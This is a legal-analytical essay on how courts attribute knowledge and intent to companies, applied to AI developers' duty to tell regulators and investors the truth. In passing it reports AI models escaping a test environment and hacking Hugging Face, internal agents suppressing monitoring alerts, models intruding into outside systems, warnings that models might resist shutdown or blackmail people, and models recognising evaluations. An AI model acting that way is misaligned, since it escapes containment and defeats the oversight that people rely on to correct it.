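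The crime required a willful failure to report as well as knowledge. The jury could find willfulness if an employee had willfully failed to file a report or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. Jurors could consider whether the bank had trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings. They convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

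The facts of the case hardly test the idea it is often cited for, that a company can know what no employee knows. The jury did not need to combine what different employees knew to conclude that the bank knew its duty. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once decided against filing because McDonough was "a good customer". An internal memo and the branch's manual also covered transactions that added up to more than $10,000.

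A purer case is a developer whose safety team knows that it tested a model without internet access and whose product team knows that customers will use the model with internet access. Under the trial judge's instruction, the company knows both facts, and arguably also knows that its claim to have tested the model as customers would use it was false. Hormio would deny this if nobody had the job of comparing the facts. Bird's account of knowledge spread across a division of labour is the philosophical view closest to the instruction, but Bird also requires the group to have mechanisms for producing true claims and using them. A jury that only adds up the facts different employees know may treat something the company should have known as something it did know.

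Adding up separate pieces of knowledge may be acceptable for a reporting duty, since the threat of conviction gives banks a reason to connect their records. But fraud requires an aim to deceive, or something close to it, and combining innocent pieces of knowledge does not produce such an aim.

### When the speaker was honest and someone else knew

US securities law forbids companies to make false or misleading statements to investors with scienter, which Posner defines as knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding a substantial risk that it was. Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, meaning a statement made without concern for whether it is true, can therefore be fraud if the risk that it is false is substantial. For predictions, the law generally requires actual knowledge that the statement was false, so a developer's claim that its next model will be safe is harder to challenge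 in court than a claim about a model it has already tested.

When a chief executive honestly repeats a falsehood that came from lower in the company, courts must decide whose state of mind counts. The Supreme Court has not settled this question, and the regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, have developed different rules. *Tellabs* came before the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Tellabs, which made equipment for telephone networks, told investors in late 2000 and early 2001 that demand for its main product was strong and that the product's successor was available. According to the complaint, its largest customer had halved its orders, Tellabs was shipping equipment that nobody had requested, and it shipped no units of the successor during the period at issue. Its shares fell from a peak of $67 to just under $16.

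Posner first considered an innocent explanation, in which a clerk accidentally overstates the company's earnings and senior managers repeat the figure in good faith. The company would then lack scienter, even if the managers had been careless. Posner accepted that collective intent is possible, since a panel of judges who agree on a decision can be said to share one. But in a company with many levels, a false statement can result from a series of acts by people none of whom meant to deceive. So a court must look at the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it. Posner suggested that a company would be liable if someone knowingly supplied false information to help it, but did not need to decide this.

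An investor may still be able to sue without naming the guilty official. Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold one million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. One could infer that officials who knew the truth had approved such a dramatic claim. The inference is that at least one well-placed person knew, who can be identified later, rather than that the company knew because its employees' fragments of knowledge added up. Posner thought the same inference reasonable for Tellabs, because the false statements were about its two most important products.

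Investors must persuade a judge that their allegations support a strong inference of scienter before they can demand the company's documents. The inference has to be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. If investors had to name the individuals responsible at this stage, companies would benefit from keeping outsiders ignorant of who had approved what.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, is more cautious. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), an investor complained that a company had made false claims about the quality of its surgical gowns. Simpson Thacher (2020), a law firm, reports that the complaint described three employees who knew of problems with the gown, but not what part they had played in writing or reviewing the statements. The court refused to treat their knowledge as the company's. It would infer scienter without a link between the employees and the statements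 only in "exceedingly rare instances", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Second Circuit Opinion on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud Class Actions* (2020). The court also held that it was not enough for the gown to be a key product that managers could be expected to know about. The complaint against Tellabs relied on more than the importance of its products, because it also described falling orders and many returns, which senior managers would have found hard to miss.

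The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, took a middle position in 2014. A court there may also count what senior managers knew if they ratified or tolerated a false statement afterwards, even if they had no part in making it. This would cover executives who read a reassuring letter after it was sent, realise it is false and leave it uncorrected. The rule resembles Ludwig's suggestion that a company's silence about a spokesperson's remark can amount to endorsement.

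The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has one of the narrowest rules. The rule applied in a 2026 trial over ExxonMobil's 2015 accounts, in which shareholders said the company had overstated its oil reserves and hidden losses on its gas operations. The case did not concern Exxon's climate forecasts. According to Goodwin's *Jury Returns Complete Defense Verdict for Exxon and Its Officers* (2026), the judge told the jury that a company has scienter "only when that state of mind is possessed by a single corporate official". After a 14-day trial, the jury found for Exxon and its officers on every claim. Goodwin, a law firm, considers the instruction a critical protection for corporate defendants. The verdict alone doesn't show that the instruction decided the case, because jurors may have thought the statements true or the officers honest.

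A company cannot always protect itself by keeping its own officials uninformed. According to Troutman (2025), the Third Circuit held in October 2025 that willful blindness, such as an egregious refusal to investigate something doubtful, can support a strong inference of scienter. A director who asks staff to hold back safety results until the company has sent its letter to the regulator could be willfully blind in this sense.

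### What the tobacco executives knew

Lackey's tobacco company is partly invented, but in 2006 an American federal judge found that the main real cigarette makers had run a scheme to defraud smokers, in breach of a racketeering statute. That finding required proof of specific intent. On appeal, the companies argued that the judge had found only a "collective intent", because the judge had compared their public statements with what each corporation as a whole knew and had not shown that any individual meant to defraud anyone.

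The D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, said it was "dubious" of the legal theory of collective intent but did not decide whether the theory was valid. In the court's view, facts known to different employees may sometimes be combined into corporate knowledge, but particular people must have the wrongful intent. It upheld the judgment because the trial judge had also found, on adequate evidence, that executives knew their own statements were false.

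Some of that evidence was direct. In a 1971 television interview, the president of Philip Morris denied that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants, although the company's head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. A vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, warned its president that people could accuse them of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that executives discussed how to respond to the evidence linking smoking to disease, not whether it was valid.

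Most of the evidence was circumstantial. The D.C. Circuit held that a court may infer intent to defraud when a company's research repeatedly shows something, its internal memoranda acknowledge it, and a senior executive then publicly denies it, even without proof that the memoranda reached that executive. The court added that such widespread knowledge showed at least reckless disregard for the truth, which was enough.

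This approach has much the same practical effect as collective intent when the facts are central to the business and widely accepted within it. The two give different answers when only one department knows a fact, because the executive may plausibly never have heard it. Private doubts held by seven members of a ten-person team would support the inference much less than decades of research and memoranda did.

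In 2010 Altria Group, the parent company of Philip Morris, asked the Supreme Court whether a company can intend to defraud without evidence that any particular individual did (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2010). The court declined to hear the case, so the judgment settles that the companies knowingly deceived smokers, but not whether a company could do so if no individual in it intended to.

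### When "we believe" is false or misleading

Official statements often express an opinion, such as "we believe that the risk is low". In 2015 the Supreme Court explained when such a statement breaks securities law, in a case about Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes. When selling shares, Omnicare had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued Omnicare under a statute that applies to documents issued when a company sells shares to the public. The statute does not require investors to prove scienter.

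Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the court, identified two ways the statement could be false. An opinion is a false statement of fact if the speaker does not hold it, but a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be mistaken. A sentence that begins "we believe" can also contain a factual claim. If a company says it believes its televisions have the best picture because they use a technology no competitor has, the claim about the technology can be false even if the company sincerely holds the opinion.

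A sincere opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. Investors expect a company that gives an opinion on its legal compliance in a formal document to have looked into it. A reasonable investor could be misled if the company did not disclose that it had never consulted a lawyer, or that it knew the government took the opposite view. But investors also know that opinions rest on evidence that points both ways. In Kagan's example, a company would not necessarily mislead anyone by leaving out a junior lawyer's doubt that a practice is legal when six more senior colleagues had approved it.

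The funds said one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried a heightened legal risk. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether leaving out this warning was misleading, taking into account the lawyer's status and expertise and the other legal advice Omnicare had. It is therefore not enough to count how many people held each view. If one specialist ran the dangerous-capability tests and six colleagues who had not seen the results approved the release, the specialist's doubts could matter more than the six approvals.

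Suppose the ten-person company had written "we believe that the risk is low" in a document covered by this rule. The directors' sincerity would probably protect it from a charge of stating a false opinion. But the statement could still be misleading, because investors would probably assume that the company's assessors broadly supported it. Seven of the ten people responsible for the assessment disagreed, which is nearly the reverse of Kagan's example. The rule resembles Hormio's demand that an organisation form its position in good faith from the best evidence it could get, but a statement that breaks the rule is misleading without necessarily being a lie. The funds had disclaimed any allegation of fraud, so the court did not have to decide whose beliefs determine whether a company believes what it says.

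### Boeing and its two pilots

Boeing's 737 Max, an airliner introduced in 2017, had an automated system called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, but agreed to defer prosecution.

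In that agreement, Boeing accepted responsibility for the actions of two of its technical pilots. In 2016 the pilots learned that MCAS could operate in a much wider range of conditions than was understood by the FAA group that decided on pilot training. They did not correct the group, and its report on training left MCAS out. The agreement also recorded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Boeing was responsible because the pilots had acted in their jobs and partly for its benefit, since extra training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. Under the directing mind rule, Boeing would probably not have been liable on the same facts.

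Prosecutors then charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other pilot. The verdict does not directly contradict Boeing's admission, because Forkner was tried for defrauding airlines, while Boeing was charged over deceiving the FAA. The jury also needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Boeing had accepted the facts in a negotiated settlement. But the company's guilt depended on its pilots' intentions, and the acquittal gave Boeing's lawyers reason to think that another jury might not be convinced the pilots had meant to deceive.

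No court convicted Boeing. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight. That May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. The Justice Department under President Trump then dropped its demand for a guilty plea, and in November 2025 O'Connor approved its request to dismiss the charge. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that Boeing instead agreed to pay $444.5 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality.

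O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability", but he also thought he had no authority to block it. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the families' appeals (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that Boeing "lied to the FAA". That charge rests on Boeing's 2021 admission about two employees. The admission does not establish that Boeing's directors knew, or that Boeing believed one thing about MCAS and told the regulator another in the sense Lackey's account requires.

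### Senior managers and company systems

Britain has since widened the directing mind rule. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, an organisation is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends the same test to all offences.

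A head of safety at an AI developer could easily be a senior manager without sitting on the board. The manager of one supermarket in a large chain probably would not be one, so the new test would not obviously change the result in Tesco's case. The test also requires a guilty individual. The 2023 Act partly addresses this through a separate offence of failing to prevent fraud. A large organisation can commit this offence without knowing of the fraud, if an employee or agent commits fraud to benefit the organisation and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this.

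Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, would look for a company's guilty state of mind in the systems of conduct, policies and practices that it adopts and operates. Her theory, systems intentionality, holds that these systems reveal the company's intentions. If a bank's software charges fees to customers who have died, a court applying her theory would ask how the system works and what the bank did when it learned of the charges, rather than look for an employee who meant to overcharge them. The theory has a philosophical precursor in French's internal decision structure, but Bant puts more weight on how the company operates in practice than on who approved what.

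The Australian High Court's 2024 decision in *Productivity Partners* gives an example of such evidence. A private college used recruiters to enrol students, who could pay their fees with government loans. It had phoned new students to check their enrolments and had withdrawn inactive students before they became liable for fees, but in 2015 it dropped both safeguards. Enrolments rose sharply, and many people owed money for courses they never completed. The court upheld findings that the college had acted unconscionably and that an executive was knowingly involved. To be liable, he had to know the facts that made the conduct unconscionable, but he did not have to believe that it was unconscionable.

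The decision shows why a change to a system can be better evidence of what a company knew than the system itself. A system may lack a safeguard because the company never thought of it, but a company that removes a safeguard it knows to be working has had to consider what the safeguard was for. The decision does not establish that the same reasoning would prove fraud, because unconscionable conduct does not always require a dishonest purpose.

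The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes that jurors infer a company's state of mind much as they infer a person's, by considering what it did, in what circumstances, and which state of mind best explains it. They would not first have to attribute that state of mind to an employee. He has also argued that the law should take a functional view of what companies know and hold them responsible for the algorithms they use in place of employees. These proposals are close to Tollefsen's interpretivism and to the functional account. They would make it harder for a company to avoid liability by pointing to how its work was divided among employees, but jurors might infer a bad motive from a bad outcome, as people often do with individuals. Jurors would therefore also need to hear innocent explanations of the conduct, such as that it was a precaution the company applies to every model.

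### The ten signatories in court

The table shows how these rules apply to the letter calling the risk low, assuming that the directors believed the letter and that the seven doubters were right, told nobody, and knew the regulator would rely on their signatures.

| Rule | Closest philosophical account | Could the company be guilty of knowingly deceiving the regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | Operative members, limited to the top | No, because the directors were sincere |
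| Rule fitted to the statute | Operative members, chosen for each question | Probably, if the statute aims at honest safety assessments |
| Any employee acting in role | Ludwig's proxy agency | Yes, if one of the seven meant to deceive and to help the company |
| Collective knowledge | Bird's distributed knowledge | It knew the risk was not low, but a court must still find intent |
| Officials behind the statement | Individual beliefs, plus a link to the assertion | Yes, if a signatory who supplied the assessment meant to deceive |
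| UK senior manager test | Operative members, including senior managers | Only if one of the seven is a senior manager who committed fraud |
| Systems intentionality | French's and functional accounts | Yes, if the company kept a sign-off system that it knew produced false assurances |

Under several of these rules, the outcome depends on why the seven signed. If they thought a signature certified only that the company had followed its procedure, they may not have intended to deceive anyone, and prosecutors would have to look elsewhere for a guilty mind. If instead a manager had told them the regulator would not approve the model without ten signatures, and they had signed to get it approved, the case against the company would be much stronger, although its directors would have known no more than in the first scenario.

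## What AI developers must tell regulators truthfully

The laws behind the Purdue, tobacco and Boeing cases were not written for AI. California, New York and the European Union have now passed laws that require truthfulness specifically from frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. These laws and the older ones that still apply differ in what a company must have known or intended before an authority can penalise it.

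| Law | Statements covered | State of mind required | Maximum penalty for a company | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether it follows its own safety framework | None, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
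| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Answers to the European Commission's formal requests | Intention or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
| US false statements offence | Material statements to the federal government | Knowledge and willfulness | Usually $500,000, or twice the gain or loss | 1948 |
| US Securities Act, section 11 | Registration documents for a public share offering | None for the company itself | Investors' losses | 1933 |

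### California's ban

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It forbids "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from the developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

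The ban omits the word "knowingly", but the Act exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely but carelessly calls a dangerous model safe therefore breaks the law without lying. If a company tells the regulator something it believes is false but the statement turns out to be true, it has lied on the traditional definition but probably hasn't broken the ban.

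Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one can break the ban without risking this fine. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The current maximum of $1 million is small for the biggest companies. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

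A company chooses much of what goes into its framework, which affects what the law can hold it to. Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility, as thezvi reports. Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalised for not complying with its frontier AI framework, but not simply for breaking a promise in another policy. However, lying about how it was carrying out the other policy could still be a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

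The good-faith exception covers only statements. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If that reading was honest and reasonable, the exception would protect a statement by OpenAI that it had complied. But if a court read the framework differently, OpenAI could still be penalised for failing to comply.

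SB 53 also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the Trump administration's pressure for a single national policy.

### New York, the European Union and federal law

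Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to National Law Review, the original forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version closely tracks California's law in many respects. If a company's staff disagreed, a court applying the original wording would have had to decide whose knowledge counted as the company's. On California's model, the court has to decide whether the company was honest and whether its statement was reasonable.

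The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission question companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request, or fails to answer. A company could therefore break this rule by reporting that its model passed every test without mentioning that the testers had skipped the hardest ones. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company is fully responsible for what they write. Article 99 also allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading national authorities in reply to a request, and the size of the fine depends partly on whether the company acted intentionally or negligently.

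A company can be negligent even if nobody there knows that an answer is wrong. In a 2023 case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a data protection law worded similarly to the AI Act. It held that an authority could fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach without showing that the management had known of it. If judges read the AI Act the same way, a company could not defend itself by saying that its staff's doubts had never reached the board.

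The general US offence of making false statements, in section 1001 of the federal criminal code, requires the speaker to act "knowingly and willfully", so careless mistakes are not crimes under it. The offence covers material statements to federal agencies, even when the speaker is not under oath, and concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme. For Congress, it covers only administrative matters, such as payments, and investigations or reviews conducted under the authority of a committee or similar body. A developer's unprompted letter to a senator may therefore fall outside the offence, but the same letter sent in reply to a committee's inquiry would be covered.

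Calvin also criticised a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed its models' intrusions into outside systems to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retracted this explanation, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The retraction alone would not prove the offence, because prosecutors would need evidence that someone knew the explanation was false when the company sent the letter.

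### The state's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its models broke out of a testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he sued under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that they had escaped.

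If staff saw the signs and ignored them, the assurances might have been dishonest, but if they missed the signs, the assurances could have been sincere. This difference would be crucial in a fraud prosecution, but the Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company intended to deceive anyone. Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models without enough safeguards, but he may not have to prove knowledge to win on the claim about its public assurances.

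OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures in the complaint. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that these include OpenAI's discovery that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

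Using a company's disclosures against it may discourage other companies from making their own. One objection to SB 53, posted on LessWrong in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason not to discuss the subject. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks of using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Silence can also count against a company in an investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office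 subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company has not answered detailed questions about incidents.

### Whose good faith?

SB 53 does not define good faith or specify whose honesty counts. If only the spokesperson's honesty counted, a company could protect itself by choosing a spokesperson who knew nothing, as in Hyska's story of the drug company. Counting every employee's honesty would let a single doubter remove the protection from almost any statement. A court could reasonably take an intermediate position, as Posner did in the Tellabs case, and examine the honesty of the people who made or approved the statement or supplied the information for it.

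On that approach, the honesty of the seven signatories who thought the letter was false would matter, because they supplied the assessment. Even if they signed only to certify the procedure, the company would have to explain why it treated their signatures as agreement.

A company can probably meet SB 53's good-faith condition if its directors honestly believe that the risk is low, even if they never consulted the safety team. Good faith means honesty alone in some legal contexts, and in others it also includes fair or reasonable conduct. SB 53 lists reasonableness as a separate condition, which would add little if good faith already included it, so honesty is the more natural meaning here.

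They would have much more trouble meeting the second condition. Large developers must describe in their framework how they review risk assessments before deciding to release a model, so it is hard to call a statement about risk reasonable if nobody did that review. Directors who avoided asking because they expected a bad answer may fail both conditions, since they suspected that the statement was false. The table applies this reading to the ten-person company, assuming that the risk was not low and the letter was therefore false.

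| What happened before the letter | Good faith? | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| The directors agreed with the seven but wrote "low" anyway | No | No |
| The directors did not ask for the reviewers' opinions | Yes, if they suspected nothing | Probably not |
| The directors asked each reviewer, but the seven hid their doubts | Yes on the directors' part, but perhaps not the seven's | Probably, unless the company had made it risky to object |
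| The directors heard the seven and sided with the three | Yes, if they were persuaded | It depends on the evidence and their reasons |
| The results that changed the seven's minds came later | Yes | Yes, but not if the company repeats the claim |

Dissent does not by itself make a statement unreasonable, and the directors' position would be stronger if they had recorded at the time why they found the three reviewers more convincing than the other seven. Disclosing the seven-to-three split in one sentence would also avoid the problem raised in the Omnicare case, because the regulator would not assume that the reviewers agreed.

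A premise-based procedure creates a harder case. Suppose the directors know that a majority of reviewers accepts each condition for a safe release, but that every reviewer rejects the conclusion that the release is safe. The directors might honestly trust the procedure. A court could still find it unreasonable to report "safe" without mentioning the unanimous disagreement, because a reasonable company would first want to find out what had gone wrong.

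### How an employee's belief can reach the regulator

SB 53 also protects some employees who contradict the official statement. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting certain dangers or violations to the attorney general or a federal authority. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. This test concerns one person's belief, so applying it doesn't require working out what the company as a whole believes.

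The seven signatories might find it hard to meet the test of specific and substantial danger if they think the risk is only moderate. But they could have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the Act by making a materially false statement to the regulator. They would not have to prove that the letter was false or that the directors knew it was.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to make disclosures anonymously. The company has to send anyone who uses it a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. If one of the seven used this channel, the directors could not easily say later that they had heard of no dissent.

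An employee who suffers retaliation for a disclosure can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof matters because a company can usually find another reason to dismiss someone it wants to get rid of.

Amendments removed contractors from the law's protection, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law protects disclosures to managers and colleagues with authority to investigate, among others, but not to journalists or outside auditors. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations to the government.

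Laws elsewhere fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, former workers and contractors who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. New York's general labour law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually try to notify the employer before going to a public body.

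### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The listed risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warns that its models might resist shutdown or try to blackmail people into keeping them running.

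Two months earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low". The two documents are consistent, because a possible catastrophe may still be unlikely. Also, the rating covers the models Anthropic had when it wrote the report, whereas a prospectus must address whatever the company may build while investors hold its shares. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the risk from current models was low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10%, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

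Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes an earlier draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic said that models' potential awareness of its evaluations was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This is relevant to the first claim in the risk report, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic can sincerely say both things if it has other evidence for that claim, so a regulator should ask what that evidence is and how much of it comes from tests the models might have recognised.

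The wording of the existential warning also affects how much it reveals about Anthropic's beliefs. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's, says that Anthropic attributed the warning to researchers and policymakers. On Marsili's commitment account, a company that writes "researchers have warned of a danger" commits itself only to the claim that researchers have given this warning. Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger.

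Anthropic also describes many dangers in terms of harm to the business. For example, it says that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or damage to its reputation. State of AI had predicted this kind of description before the filing. The filing describes dangers this way partly because companies write risk factors to tell investors how they might lose money.

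Investors misled by a blog post generally have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless, and that they relied on the post in buying or selling shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, once a registration document takes effect, people who buy the registered shares can sue over a materially false statement or misleading omission in it without proving that the company knew of it. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it took care, though under the Omnicare ruling a sincere opinion is not false just because it proves mistaken. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability for most of the document if they reasonably investigated and had reasonable grounds to believe that it was accurate. SB 53's exception is similar but does not explicitly require an investigation.

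The possible cost is also far higher. If Anthropic raised $100 billion, the upper figure Hindustan Times reports, and its shares then fell by 40% because investors discovered a misstatement, its liability could reach $40 billion. The special protection US securities law gives to companies' predictions also does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic can still amend the filing before it takes effect.

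Section 11 liability encourages companies to list every danger in a prospectus, because leaving one out is riskier than including one that never happens. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of what the company's leaders fear than the same warning in a document meant to reassure people. A false reassurance in the prospectus would also expose the company to lawsuits, so it has more reason to check such claims before it files.

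Only investors can recover losses under section 11, so someone injured by a model has no claim under it, however misleading the prospectus was. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies need a second prospectus, about the risks to everyone else. California's closest equivalent is the risk summaries that SB 53 requires, but a large developer that misleads the public in them faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

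## What auditors can learn from asking staff

A regulator who reads a developer's risk summary can't tell from the text how many of the people behind it agree with it. The obvious way to find out is to ask them. Anthropic surveyed some of its staff in early 2026 and published the result. METR then spent seven weeks examining how the company had surveyed them.

### Sixteen people and one question

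In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered the danger that AI models could automate research and development, which might upset the balance of power between countries or make AI itself progress too fast to control. It rated the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, as "very low". The rating depended on the claim that the model could not fully automate research and was not very close to doing so. To check this, Anthropic compared the model with an entry-level researcher.

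Anthropic's usual tests could no longer settle whether Claude Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. On most tasks in one internal set, the model scored at or near the maximum. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the threshold of 0.6 below which Anthropic would rule out a match. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). Anthropic reported that none of the participants "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

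Five of the sixteen staff first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message, and wrote in the model's system card that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

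METR wrote two versions of its review, which it published in May. In the original, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to report that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR also noticed that the survey question mentioned only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of its report, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. In the updated version, METR removed both complaints because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it kept its other criticisms.

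Nobody has shown that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone. It had disclosed the five changed answers in the system card, and METR learned of the missing answer from Anthropic itself. But the published sentence was inaccurate, and the error favoured the company's conclusion.

### What "under 50%" can hide

The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the replacement almost impossible had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it almost 50% likely. The table shows four hypothetical groups of sixteen people who would each have produced the result Anthropic published.

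| Private estimates | Number who tick "under 50%" | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All say 1% | 16 | 1% |
| Fifteen say 1%, one says 45% | 16 | 4% |
| Eight say 10%, eight say 40% | 16 | 25% |
| All say 40% | 16 | 40% |

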